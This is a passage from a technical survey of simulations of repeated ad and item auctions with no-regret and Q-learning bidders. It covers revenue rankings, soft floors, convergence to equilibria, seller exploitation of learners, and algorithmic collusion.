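In both experiments, every format's realised welfare ratio was well above the ratios in the worst-case examples, though somewhat lower with whole auctions than with independent draws. Revenue was less consistent. The ranking of formats roughly matched the two-bidder theory with independent draws, but with whole auctions both GSP formats earned less than VCG, although in the theory greedy GSP earns the same as VCG. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the revenue ranking can be highly sensitive to the distribution of values.

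### What 100 rounds can show

The bidders had little time to learn. With 21 bids and 100 rounds, the regret bound for exponential weights is about 0.35 per round, where the highest possible value is 1. A bidder with a value of 0.35 could stay within that bound while earning nothing in any round, even if a fixed bid would have won it the top slot for free every time. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 4,900 rounds.

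The bidders may still be far from finished learning after 100 rounds. At the learning rate that minimises the bound, about 0.17, a bid that would have earned 0.1 more than another in every round is only 2.4 times as likely to be chosen after 50 rounds, and 5.7 times as likely after 100. The samples come equally from all 100 rounds, so many of them reflect nearly random bidding.

The welfare theory also guarantees nothing at this level of regret. The semi-smoothness argument for greedy allocation gives a lower bound of half the best possible welfare minus the bidders' total regret. Half the best possible welfare is at most 1.72 here, even if every value is 1, while total regret could be as high as 9 × 0.35 = 3.15. Actual regret may have been far below 3.15, but the paper does not report it.

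The runs are short to limit computing time. Each round takes 181 auctions, so one set of values requires 18,300 auctions per format, including the 200 samples. The 200 sets and four formats together require 14.6 million auctions.

The 2021 preprint is also inconsistent about the procedure. Its main text describes a random phase before the 100 rounds, but the appendix lists zero exploration steps. One version of the pseudocode has ten bidders, five slots, 1,000 rounds and a regret test, but the version for these two experiments has no regret test.

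High welfare is weak evidence of successful learning in this design, because a bidder cannot bid above its value and those with higher values therefore tend to bid more from the start. Take a single slot and two bidders with values 1 and r, each bidding at random between 0 and its value. The second wins with probability r/2, so the expected welfare ratio is

$$1-\frac{r(1-r)}{2},$$

which is never below 0.875. With nine bidders, one with a value of 1 and eight with 0.5, random bidding still achieves 0.78. Differences between ad types could push the ratio lower in the actual experiments, but bidders who have learned nothing may also beat the worst-case examples.

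The revenue results do suggest some learning. In the standard model with one common discount curve, GSP charges at least as much as VCG for the same bids. GSP earned less than VCG in the third experiment, so if that also holds with ad types, its bidders must have learned to bid lower.

The ban on overbidding makes sense for cautious advertisers, but it also affects the comparison of formats because it rules out the equilibrium that theory predicts for greedy VCG. In the two-bidder solution, A bids 4.2 times its value under greedy VCG. If A could bid no more than its value, expected revenue would rise from 0.019 to 0.021 and the allocation would become efficient, so greedy VCG would no longer tie with optimal allocation under GSP pricing.

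Using bids as values adds a further error that may differ between ad types. If the real auction had led bidders to shade their bids as GSP does in the two-bidder model, advertisers A and B, who both have values of 0.8, would appear in the data with values of 0.504 and 0.12. Rescaling each advertiser's bids separately also makes a large advertiser look like a small one. Elzayn and colleagues call their data a reasonable proxy for real values, and note that advertisers on the platform compete in many auctions at once. With so many simplifications, the change in ranking shows that a result from one dataset may not carry over to another, but it does not show which format would earn the platform more.

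### Shopping searches and partial feedback

The study by Chen and colleagues, two of them at Amazon, has only one ad slot but makes the bidders' situation more realistic. An advertiser chooses one bid and the set of searches to which it applies before knowing what the shopper will type. A seller of Apple accessories might target "iPhone charger" but not "USB charger". The advertiser's value per click and its ad's chance of a click both depend on the search, and the slot goes to the ad with the highest bid multiplied by chance of a click. Rivals' values change from round to round, and a value of zero simulates a bidder's absence from that round.

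Advertisers may also not know the exact pricing rule, so Chen and colleagues use learners that need only payoffs. One is exponential weights with full feedback, which they call Hedge. The other, EXP3-IX, is a bandit learner like Exp3, but it divides the observed loss by the choice's probability plus a small constant, rather than by the probability alone. If a choice with probability 0.01 has a loss of 1, Exp3 estimates the loss as 100, while EXP3-IX with a constant of 0.01 estimates it as 50. EXP3-IX's estimates are slightly too low on average but much less noisy.

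The study first tests both learners on ordinary auctions for one search, with values and bids on a grid of 21 points from 0 to 1. Exponential weights ran for 400,000 rounds and EXP3-IX for a million. The table shows average revenue over the last tenth of the rounds in five runs.

| Auction | Exponential weights | EXP3-IX |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, 2 bidders | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| Second-price, 2 bidders | 0.326 | 0.335 |
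| First-price, 10 bidders | 0.831 | 0.780 |
| Second-price, 10 bidders | 0.833 | 0.772 |

Chen and colleagues compare these figures with the theoretical revenue for continuous values, which is 0.333 with two bidders and 0.818 with ten. A fairer benchmark for the second-price auction is the revenue from honest bidding on the same grid, which is 0.325 and 0.834. Revenue with exponential weights was within 0.001 of this benchmark in both cases. With EXP3-IX and ten bidders, revenue was still about 7% below it after a million rounds, so limited feedback slows learning considerably even where honest bidding is optimal.

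### A revenue ranking that depends on the learner

The study's main example has three bidders and two equally likely searches. In each round, every bidder has one of three types, with equal probability. The table shows each type's value per impression, which is its value per click times its click rate.

| Type | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
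| 3 | 0.025 | 0.200 |

Chen and colleagues compare first-price and second-price auctions with a soft floor, a rule some ad exchanges use. If the second-highest bid is at or above the floor, the winner pays that bid. If only the highest bid reaches the floor, the winner pays the floor. If no bid reaches it, the highest bidder still wins but pays its own bid, whereas with an ordinary reserve price the seller would keep the slot.

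| Format | Revenue, exponential weights | Revenue, EXP3-IX |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Second-price | 0.086 | 0.051 |
| Soft floor of 0.65 | 0.074 | 0.081 |

The second-price auction earned the most with one learner and the least with the other. The soft floor came second with both, which Chen and colleagues take as some support for using it. All three bidders draw their types from the same distribution, which would make revenue equal in all three formats if there were only a single search.

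The ranking under EXP3-IX may reflect unfinished learning. A learner chooses among 21 × 4 = 84 combinations of bid and targeted searches, and each type comes up in about 333,000 of the million rounds. With these numbers, the standard Exp3 regret bound is about 0.09 per round in money, more than any format's revenue. The study's plots show type 1 bidders still switching between searches at the end of the run. But Chen and colleagues report similar patterns in longer runs, so more time may not remove the difference.

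In the pseudocode, the exponential-weights learner divides past payoffs by 0.02, which gives a learning rate of 50. At that rate it almost always picks the option with the best record so far, and the usual regret guarantee does not apply. If the code does the same, the comparison is between two styles of learning as well as two levels of feedback.

Chen and colleagues tabulate revenue but not welfare. The revenue figures set a rough minimum for welfare, because a bidder that loses money on average has regret relative to always bidding 0. The best possible welfare in this example averages 0.140 per impression, so revenue of 0.086 implies a welfare ratio of at least about 0.61 for the second-price auction under exponential weights, if the bidders did not lose money. Under EXP3-IX the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 0.36, and the rest of the best possible welfare could have gone to the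 bidders or been lost through misallocation.

### Soft floors against reserve prices

A second set of simulations uses a single search again to test whether soft floors help when one bidder may be much stronger than the others. Two regular bidders have values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 with equal probability. Two strong bidders with a value of 2 each take part half the time. Each simulation ran for 500,000 rounds, and Chen and colleagues averaged revenue over the last 50,000 rounds and five runs.

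| Floor | Revenue, soft floor | Revenue, reserve price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 0.893 | 0.998 |
| 1.0 | 0.766 | 1.005 |
| 1.8 | 0.813 | 1.366 |
| 2.0 | 0.836 | 0.046 |

A reserve of 1.8 earns the most because at least one strong bidder is present 75% of the time, but it excludes the regular bidders. A reserve of 0.6 lets some of them compete and still earns more than any soft floor tested. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with other distributions of the regular bidders' values. They conclude that soft floors are unlikely to raise revenue when there is only one search, but may when bidders target several.

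The small gain from a soft floor of 0.2 is within the error of the method. With honest bids and no floor, the second-price auction would earn 0.99. The simulation understates that revenue by 0.025, which is more than the apparent gain of 0.020. The standard deviation between runs is only 0.0001, but it does not reflect this error because every run has the same bias. The error is far too small to explain the advantage of the 1.8 reserve.

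Indifferent bidders may explain part of the bias. A strong bidder with a value of 2 who faces a reserve of 2 earns nothing whether it wins or loses, so its learner has no reason to bid 2. Revenue falls to 0.046, compared with 1.5 under honest bidding. In these simulations, a reserve slightly below a common bidder value is much safer than one equal to it.

### Working back from bids to values

Chen and colleagues also use the learners to estimate values from real bids, instead of treating the bids as values. They start by setting each value equal to the observed bid and simulate the auction. If a bidder with an assumed value of 1 learns to bid 0.8 but the real bid was 1, the implied value is 1/0.8 = 1.25. They then move the assumed value a fifth of the way there, to 1.05, and simulate again.

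They applied this to bids for two searches on a large shopping site, one with few bidders and one with many, and the estimates settled within a few repetitions. For the search with few bidders, they tried three pricing rules, and the inferred values depended on the rule. The method therefore needs the right pricing rule as well as a realistic model of learning.

A second-price auction can be used to check the inference procedure, because honest bidders' inferred values should equal their bids. Chen and colleagues found that simulated bidders with low values bid less than those values, and suggest that these bidders win too rarely to learn the best bid. The procedure compensates by inferring higher values, so incomplete learning in the simulation causes it to overestimate how much real low bidders value the slot.

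## Simulations with fixed values: how the learning rule selects the outcome

The underbidding that Chen and colleagues saw in second-price auctions also occurs with only two bidders whose values never change, and Kolumbus and Nisan proved that longer runs do not eliminate it. Which outcome the bidders reach depends on the learning rule, the auction format and how the run begins.

### Why a losing bidder stops learning

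In Kolumbus and Nisan's main example, one bidder has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.5, and neither may bid above its value. If both bid their values in a second-price auction, the first wins and pays 0.5. With exponential weights, the first bidder won every auction after a short initial phase, but paid only 0.27 on average. They also tried follow the perturbed leader, a rule that adds random noise to each bid's past total payoff and picks the bid with the highest result. The average price was 0.26, though it varied much more.

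To see why, suppose bids are multiples of 0.05. For the low bidder, a bid of 0.5 never earns less than any lower bid, so the probability of bidding 0.5 never falls below its initial 1/11. The high bidder therefore keeps losing some auctions when it bids 0.5 or less but always wins when it bids 0.55, so it soon stops making the lower bids.

From then on, every bid the low bidder can make loses and earns zero. Exponential weights changes the relative probabilities of two bids only when their payoffs differ, so the low bidder's probabilities stop changing while it is still bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5. If it had learned nothing, its average bid would be 0.25. The early rounds in which the high bidder bid low raise the average only to 0.27.

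Neither bidder has any regret, since the low bidder could not have won at a profit with any fixed bid. The final bids form a Nash equilibrium, and the item goes to the bidder who values it most. Revenue is 46% lower than under honest bidding, but a researcher who checked only regret and the welfare ratio would miss this. Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar pattern in GSP auctions for two ad slots.

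The low price also gives people a reason to enter false values into their own bidding programs. Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user enters 0.4, the program always loses. If the user enters 1, the program always wins at an average price of about 0.27, and the user earns about 0.13 per round. Entering a still higher value lowers the price further, toward half the value that the rival entered, because the program spends even fewer rounds bidding low and the rival learns even less.

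### Exploration and changing values

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, reached the opposite conclusion about second-price auctions. Their bidders start with a long phase of uniformly random bids and record what each bid would have earned. They then switch to a mean-based learning rule, which rarely plays bids whose past average payoff is clearly below the best. Exponential weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are examples. With high probability, these bidders end up bidding their true values.

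Random bidding helps because it gives the low bidder occasions to win. Take the low bidder with value 0.5 again, and let its rival bid uniformly between 0 and 1. A bid that is d below the value misses profitable wins and costs d²/2 per round on average. For d = 0.1 this is only 0.005, so learning takes a long time. After E rounds of exploration, exponential weights with learning rate η makes that bid less likely than the honest bid by a factor of

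$$e^{-\eta E d^2/2}.$$

With η = 0.01, the low bidder's average bid would rise from 0.25 to about 0.42 after 10,000 random rounds, and to about 0.475 after 100,000. The high bidder learns much faster because its mistakes cost more. If the random phase ends too early, the high bidder stops bidding low and the low bidder's probabilities stop changing again. The usual learning rate for a run of T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so the random phase must be much longer than √T rounds to bring the price close to 0.5.

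The two studies also differ in that Feng and colleagues draw new values in every round, so a bidder that loses one round may have the highest value in the next. Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the different results to exploration, while Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, attribute them to the changing values. Both factors can supply the missing information, and the calculation above shows that exploration can do so even with fixed values. But the effect of exploration ends with the random phase, whereas changing values keep giving every bidder a reason to bid honestly.

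Feng and colleagues' proof combines the two. During exploration, the honest bid builds up a lead in total earnings over every other bid. This lead cannot shrink, because in a second-price auction the honest bid never earns less than another bid in any round. Once the bidders are mostly honest, their changing values make the bids random enough for the lead to keep growing. The guarantee needs very long exploration. For two bidders with ten equally likely values, its formula requires about 5.6 million random rounds before the random phase contributes less than 5% to the bound on dishonest bids. Learning was much faster in the experiments.

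For first-price auctions, Feng and colleagues prove convergence to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium only for two bidders with uniform values, who end up within one grid step of bidding half their values. Exploration is unusually helpful in this case because bidding half one's value is also the best reply to uniformly random bids, so bidders already learn the equilibrium bid in the random phase. If the distribution function of values were v², the equilibrium bid would be 2v/3, but bidders would still learn to bid v/2 in the random phase and would have to correct this later.

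### Learning rates and randomised auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan's two bidders learn at the same rate. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the outcome of a second-price auction can change when the rates differ. If the high bidder uses rate η_H, it needs roughly 1/η_H rounds to stop bidding low. In that time the low bidder's honest bid builds up a payoff lead proportional to 1/η_H. If the low bidder's own rate is η_L, the honest bid becomes more likely than another bid by a factor of about

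$$e^{c\,\eta_L/\eta_H},$$

where c depends on the values, the grid and the bid in question. With equal rates this factor does not grow with the length of the run, so the low bidder keeps underbidding however long the auction continues. If the low bidder's rate becomes many times the high bidder's as runs get longer, the low bidder learns to bid honestly. A simulation that gives both bidders the same learning rate thus makes a choice that affects revenue.

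A bidder may not know whether it will be the high or the low one when it sets its rate. If both values come from the same distribution, the low bidder fails to learn honest bidding at least half the time. A reserve price does not solve the problem either. A second-price auction with the right reserve earns the most possible when bidders are honest and their values come independently from the same regular distribution, but Aggarwal and colleagues prove that some randomised auctions earn more than it does when bidders are mean-based learners with fixed values.

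Their remedy is to let the low bidder win occasionally. In what they call the staircase auction, the seller picks one of two bidders at random and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid. A picked bidder with value v who bids b pays b²/2 on average and earns

$$vb-\frac{b^2}{2},$$

which is largest when b = v. Every other bid earns strictly less, whatever the rival does, so even a bidder with a low value can learn to bid honestly. However, the auction often gives the item to the wrong bidder or to nobody. With honest bids of 1 and 0.5, it yields welfare of 0.625 and revenue of about 0.31. The revenue is still higher than the 0.27 from the second-price auction with learners, but well below 0.5.

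A seller can mix the two formats, using the staircase auction in a small share q of the rounds. Learning then takes about √T/q rounds, during which the seller loses revenue because the low bidder underbids. After that, the seller loses about qT in total from the staircase rounds. The two losses are equal when q is about $T^{-1/4}$, for a total loss of about $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can do much better if the seller uses the same rules throughout.

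The loss is smaller if the seller uses the staircase auction first and then switches permanently to the second-price auction. With this approach, the loss grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of about 32,000. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance, since bidders who could influence it might gain by bidding dishonestly.

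### First-price auctions and co-undominated equilibria

In first-price auctions with the same values of 1 and 0.5, Kolumbus and Nisan's exponential-weights bidders did reach a price of about 0.5. When both bidders had a value of 1, the price rose very slowly towards 1. These auctions also have low-revenue coarse correlated equilibria (CCE), so the regret condition alone cannot explain the result.

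To explain it, Kolumbus and Nisan define a narrower class of equilibria. In a given CCE, one bid weakly dominates another if it earns at least as much against every bid the rival makes with positive probability, and more against at least one of them. The CCE is co-undominated if no bidder ever makes a weakly dominated bid.

The earlier CCE with four pairs of bids fails this test because each bidder bids 0 in a quarter of the rounds. A bid of 0.01 beats a rival's bid of 0 instead of tying with it, and does no worse against the rival's other three bids.

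If the play of two mean-based no-regret bidders converges to a single distribution, that distribution must be a co-undominated CCE. Suppose it contained such a dominated bid. The dominating bid would earn more in a fixed share of the rounds and never less in the others, so its lead in total payoff would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A mean-based learner would then almost never choose the dominated bid, so that bid could not keep a positive share of the record of play.

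In a first-price auction, this condition forces the price close to the lower of the two values. Look at the lowest bid that each bidder ever makes. There are two cases if the high bidder's lowest bid is well below the lower value:

- **The lowest bids are equal.** Raising this bid by one step turns ties into wins and costs little, so the higher bid dominates it.
- **The lowest bids differ.** The lower one always loses and earns nothing. It is undominated only if every available bid that never loses money also earns nothing. But the bidder could make a profit by bidding just under its rival's value or its own, whichever is lower.

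Both cases lead to a contradiction. The high bidder also has no reason to bid more than one step above the lower value. Its bids therefore lie within about two steps of that value, and on a fine grid it almost always wins if its value is clearly higher.

In a second-price auction, the same condition guarantees that the bidder with the higher value wins, but not that it pays the lower value. This is because once the lower-value bidder always loses, all its bids earn zero and none dominates another.

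Delegating bids to these programs thus reverses the usual incentives of the two formats. First-price auctions between the programs produce the same winner and price as a second-price auction with truthful bids. Users therefore gain almost nothing by entering false values in a first-price auction, but they can gain by doing so in a second-price auction.

### When first-price bids settle

Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price theorem applies only if the record of play converges, which they conjecture always happens with exponential weights. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether mean-based learners converge to a Nash equilibrium without randomised bids depends on how many bidders share the highest value. In its model, values and bids are whole numbers, and every bidder bids below its value.

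| Bidders with the highest value v | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Three or more | All of them bid v − 1 |
| Two | Both bid v − 1, or both bid v − 2, in almost every round |
| One | Bids may never settle |

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 4. A bid of 1 beats or ties more rival bids than a bid of 0 and earns more whenever payoffs differ, so mean-based learners stop bidding 0. Once nobody bids 0, a bid of 2 does better than a bid of 1 for the same reason. The process can stop when both bid 2, because on this coarse grid neither gains by raising its bid to 3. With three bidders, a tie at 2 would earn each only 2/3, while a bid of 3 would earn 1, so they all move up to 3.

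Deng and colleagues ran the two-bidder case 1,000 times with each of two learning rules. Exponential weights ended at 3 in every run. Epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the bid with the best record but sometimes bids at random, less and less often over time, ended at 2 in 868 runs and at 3 in 132. Its random bids may explain the difference, because a bid of 2 earns 2 against a random bid of 0 or 1, while a bid of 3 earns only 1. On this coarse grid, the choice of learning rule can change the price by a third, but if bids rose in cents, the two equilibria would be only a cent apart.

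When one bidder has the highest value, bids can cycle. In one experiment, two bidders had values of 8 and 6. Under epsilon-greedy, the higher-value bidder mostly bid 6 but sometimes bid at random, so the lower-value bidder earned most by bidding 3 and winning some of the random rounds. In response, the higher-value bidder lowered its bid to 5. The lower-value bidder then returned to 5, and the higher-value bidder went back to 6. Under exponential weights, the higher-value bidder seemed to settle at 6 while the lower-value bidder's bids kept changing.

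Such cycles do not always reduce revenue. In another example from Deng and colleagues, three bidders with values of 10, 7 and 7 repeat the bids (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6), (7, 1, 1). The third set of bids is not a Nash equilibrium, because the first bidder could win with a bid of 2. But the first bidder still wins and pays 7 in every round, as in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

These results also do not establish how quickly bidding converges. Deng and colleagues' upper bound on the time grows exponentially with the highest value, measured in bid steps, although their experiments converged much sooner. The 2026 paper *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* studies bidders who repeatedly shift their bid probabilities in the direction that raises profit. It reports that no one had previously proved that simple no-regret learners reach the second-price outcome without restrictions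 such as having three bidders tied for the highest value. Ipsen and Skoulakis's revenue guarantee needs no such restriction, but it requires bidders to have low swap regret.

### Bids that rise and fall together

First-price auctions for more than one slot give the seller less protection. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate two bidders who each value a click at 1 and compete for two ad slots with click rates of 1 and 0.5. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each pays its own bid per click. Total welfare is always 1.5, so only its division between bidders and seller can vary.

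In the Nash equilibrium, each bidder independently draws a bid between 0 and 1/2 from the distribution

$$F(x)=\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A bidder that bids x then earns ½(1 − x)(1 + F(x)) = ½, whatever x is. Each bidder earns 0.5, and the seller gets the remaining 0.5, or 33% of welfare.

Over the whole simulation, each bidder's bids had this same distribution, but the two bids stayed almost identical. Simple best replies may explain this. A bidder facing a bid of x can bid slightly more, take the top slot and earn about 1 − x, or bid 0, take the lower slot for free and earn 0.5. Outbidding earns more until x reaches 1/2. The bids therefore climb together until one bidder drops to 0, the other follows, and the climb begins again.

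Both bidders benefit from this pattern. When both bid x, each gets the top slot half the time and earns ¾(1 − x) on average. Averaged over F, this is ¾ ln 2 ≈ 0.52, and the seller's share falls slightly to 31%. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this outcome is a CCE, but not that exponential weights must reach it. Other distributions of identical bids are also CCE. For example, if the common bid were uniform between 0 and 1/2, each bidder would earn 0.5625 and the seller would get 25%.

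The seller's share can fall much further if users enter false values. In simulations where the entered values differ, the program with the lower value w matches its rival's bid in a share w/v of rounds, where v is the higher value, and bids 0 in the rest. Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved this rule, but it predicted the simulated payoffs well. They use it to find values from which neither user would want to deviate.

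In the resulting equilibrium, one user enters as high a value as possible and the other enters about 0.54. The second user's program almost always bids 0 and gets the lower slot for free, so that user earns about 0.5. The first user's program wins the top slot at an average price of 1/6, so that user earns about 5/6. The seller earns 1/6, which is 11% of welfare. Each user would rather enter the high value, but if both do, they lose money. The 11% therefore depends on the users somehow settling who takes which role.

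### Sellers who adapt to the learners

All these revenue figures assume that the seller keeps its rules fixed or, like Aggarwal and colleagues' seller, chooses any changes in advance. A seller who watches the bids and knows how the bidders learn can earn far more. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.5 can bid 0 or 1 and always chooses the bid with the higher total payoff so far. For 500 rounds the seller gives the bidder the item for free whenever it bids 1, so the total payoff from bidding 1 reaches 250. The seller then charges 1 for the item. The bidder now loses 0.5 per round but keeps bidding 1 for another 500 rounds, until that total is back to zero.

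The seller has collected 500 in 1,000 rounds, which is the item's full value to the bidder over those rounds. The bidder has no regret, because always bidding 0 would also have earned nothing. The seller does not need to know the value, since it can charge 1 until the bidder stops. With a value of 0.2, the bidder would stop after 125 paid rounds, and the seller would have collected 125 in 625 rounds, again the full value.

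This scheme works only because the bidder is willing to bid above its value. Aggarwal and colleagues rule out overbidding and note that, without this restriction, a seller can extract all the welfare from mean-based learners when values change every round. Mark Braverman and co-authors proved this for one bidder in 2018, and later work extended it to several. Braverman and co-authors also showed that a seller can earn more than Myerson's optimal auction, the best a seller can do against fully rational bidders, just by adjusting the reserve price of a first-price auction over time.

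Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, shows that bidders can protect themselves by describing their strategies differently, without a new learning rule. A bidder learns how much probability to give each bid, rather than a separate bid for each value, and assigns higher bids to higher values. If the possible bids are 0, 1/2 and 1, the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) mean bidding 0 for the lowest 50% of its values, 1/2 for the next 40% and 1 for the highest 10%. After each round, the bidder computes how its expected profit would change with each probability and gives these rates of change to exponential weights, or any other no-regret algorithm, as if they were payoffs.

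For each round, the proof constructs an imaginary auction that allocates the item in the same way but makes honest bidding optimal. Its expected revenue cannot exceed that of Myerson's auction. Zhao shows that the seller's extra revenue over this imaginary auction equals the total gain that the slopes predict if every bidder moved all its probability to a bid of 0. The regret guarantee limits the sum of these predicted gains over the run. With n bidders and K + 1 possible bids, the seller's total revenue over T rounds can therefore exceed Myerson's by at most an amount proportional to

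$$n\sqrt{T\ln K}.$$

For two bidders with independent values uniform between 0 and 1, Myerson's auction earns 5/12 ≈ 0.42 per round, and a first-price auction in equilibrium earns 1/3. Average welfare is at most 2/3. A seller who exploits ordinary learners might earn close to 2/3 per round, but against Zhao's learners its revenue could not stay much above 0.42 on average. This limit holds even if the seller changes the format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bidder who bids 0 pays nothing. It also requires that bidders' values be independent of their rivals' values, that bidders know the distribution of their own values, and that they see after each round what every possible bid would have won and cost.

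## Simulations with random values: equilibrium bidding or collusion

Most simulations with random values have ended with revenue close to the Bayes-Nash prediction. The best-known evidence of low bids comes from bidders who have fixed values and use Q-learning, a popular learning rule that does not guarantee low regret.

### Q-learning with fixed values

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two bidders that both value an item at 1. Each can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction, both bid 0.90 or both bid 0.95.

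A Q-learning bidder keeps an estimate Q(b), for every bid b, of its total future profit if it makes that bid now. After bidding b and earning r, it updates

$$Q(b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(b)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{b'}Q(b')\bigr].$$

The learning rate α is 0.05, and the discount factor γ, which sets the weight on future profits, is 0.99. In round t, the bidder bids at random with probability $0.025\,e^{-0.0002t}$ and otherwise makes the bid with the highest estimate. All estimates start above anything it could earn, so it tries every bid early on.

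Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In the second-price auction, the bidders ended up bidding 0.95. In the first-price auction, average revenue was only 0.24 and varied widely between runs. Two bidders choosing uniformly at random would have paid 0.66 on average, so a failure to learn does not by itself explain the low revenue.

Under the exploration formula, each bidder would make only about 125 random bids in a million rounds, nearly all in the first 20,000. To check whether the bidders had stopped exploring too soon, Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million rounds with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. First-price bids stayed low but kept moving between several levels.

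Their explanation starts with two bidders who both bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 a round on average, so its estimate for that bid approaches 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. Eventually one tries bidding 0.35, wins every round and switches to that bid. The other keeps losing, tries other bids and may also settle on 0.35. Both then win half the time again but pay more, so their estimates for 0.35 fall towards 32.5. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the bid it makes, so the estimate for 0.30 may still reflect a time when that bid earned more. Both bidders are then likely to return to 0.30.

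In a first-price auction, a bidder also learns to outbid its rival by only one step, since any higher bid costs more. In a second-price auction all winning bids cost the same, so nothing pulls the winner's bid back down. Two further tests support this account:

- **Mixed payment rules:** Banchio and Skrzypacz let the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids. The share of competitive outcomes rose gradually with the weight on the losing bid. Only the pure second-price auction makes honest bidding optimal, so that property alone cannot explain the difference.
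- **A push towards low bids:** when they made the bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid with a nearly optimal estimate, bids fell below the Nash level in the second-price auction too.

### More feedback and more competition

First-price bids rose almost to the Nash level when the seller announced the lowest bid that would have won. Bidders could then update the estimates for all their bids after every round. The term γ max Q is the same for every bid in such an update, so it cancels when the bidder compares them. The comparison then depends only on what each bid would have earned, with more weight on recent rounds. Once the rival bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 earns nothing, and the bidder soon stops favoring it. Google began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won when it moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

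Other changes had weaker effects. With a third bidder, low bids in first-price auctions became less common at γ = 0.99 but returned at γ = 0.999. A reserve price of 0.2 mostly removed outcomes below that price. Banchio and Skrzypacz also added an outside bid drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The two learners would then have earned the most if both had bid 0.5, but they usually bid 0.60 or 0.65.

### Why the no-regret theory does not apply

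If both bidders bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 per round. A fixed bid of 0.30 would earn 0.70 against the same rival bids, so each bidder has a regret of 0.325 per round. This is far from a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), and the revenue guarantees for no-regret learners do not apply.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study a related puzzle in which two sellers set prices. In earlier simulations, Q-learning sellers gained about 70% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring over competitive ones. In Nisan and Zerah's simulations, sellers using exponential weights or follow the perturbed leader reached competitive prices. They attribute the difference to foresight. A Q-learner that remembers recent prices can learn that a price cut leads to a less profitable state, and so reject a cut that would raise its immediate profit.

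Sellers provably reach competitive prices if they avoid any action that has done worse than the same alternative in almost every past round. Mean-based learners and learners with no swap regret both satisfy this condition. Low regret against fixed prices is not enough, because sellers can be constructed that have no such regret and still collude.

Their positive result does not carry over directly to Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction. The proof repeatedly removes actions that are strictly worse than another action whatever the rival does, and no bid between 0.05 and 0.95 is strictly worse in this way. For example, all bids below 0.95 earn zero against a rival bid of 0.95. The relevant argument for first-price auctions is Kolumbus and Nisan's argument about weakly dominated bids, which covers mean-based learners whose play converges.

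### Changing the parameters and mixing algorithms

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, repeated the first-price experiment with the same values and bids. They ran each combination of learners 100 times for 500,000 rounds. Two identical Q-learners with Banchio and Skrzypacz's parameters again bid low, but several changes raised the bids:

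- Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.25 brought bids closer to equilibrium.
- Starting all estimates at zero, with a constant exploration rate of 0.025, led to the Nash equilibrium. With the same exploration rate but high initial estimates, bids kept returning to low levels.
- Giving the two Q-learners different parameters raised revenue.
- Pairing a Q-learner with Exp3, the bandit version of exponential weights, led both to the Nash equilibrium, though more slowly than when two Exp3 bidders met.

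They also tested three other bandit algorithms. Epsilon-greedy bids at random in a constant 5% of rounds. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average profit for each bid from its current beliefs and makes the bid with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to the average profit of bids it has rarely tried. Most pairings reached the Nash equilibrium. But two UCB1 bidders facing each other settled at low bids, and some pairings of Q-learning with UCB1 or epsilon-greedy also ended below equilibrium. Their conclusion that pairs of different algorithms always converge to equilibrium is therefore slightly too strong.

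Bichler and colleagues interpret the low bids as a failure to learn, not as collusion. The equilibrium bids are at the top of the grid, so almost any mistake reduces revenue. But the Q-learners' bids are far below random bids, and the high initial estimates help keep them there. Whether to call this collusion depends on the definition. The bidders earn more than in equilibrium, but they cannot remember past rounds, so they cannot carry out a plan to punish a rival.

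*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied ten features of the Q-learning experiment at once, including the number of bidders, the discount factor and the method of exploration. Over 1,024 runs of 100,000 auctions, final revenue averaged 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Increasing the number of bidders from two to four raised revenue by 0.17, and increasing the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered it by 0.09. First-price auctions earned about 0.04 less than second-price auctions when the discount factor was 0.95 and about 0.05 more when it was 0.

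One of Rawat's results conflicts with Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding on feedback. Averaged over the other settings, first-price revenue was about 0.035 higher when bidders updated only the bid they had made. The benefit of giving bidders more feedback may therefore depend on the rest of the algorithm.

### Drawing new values every round

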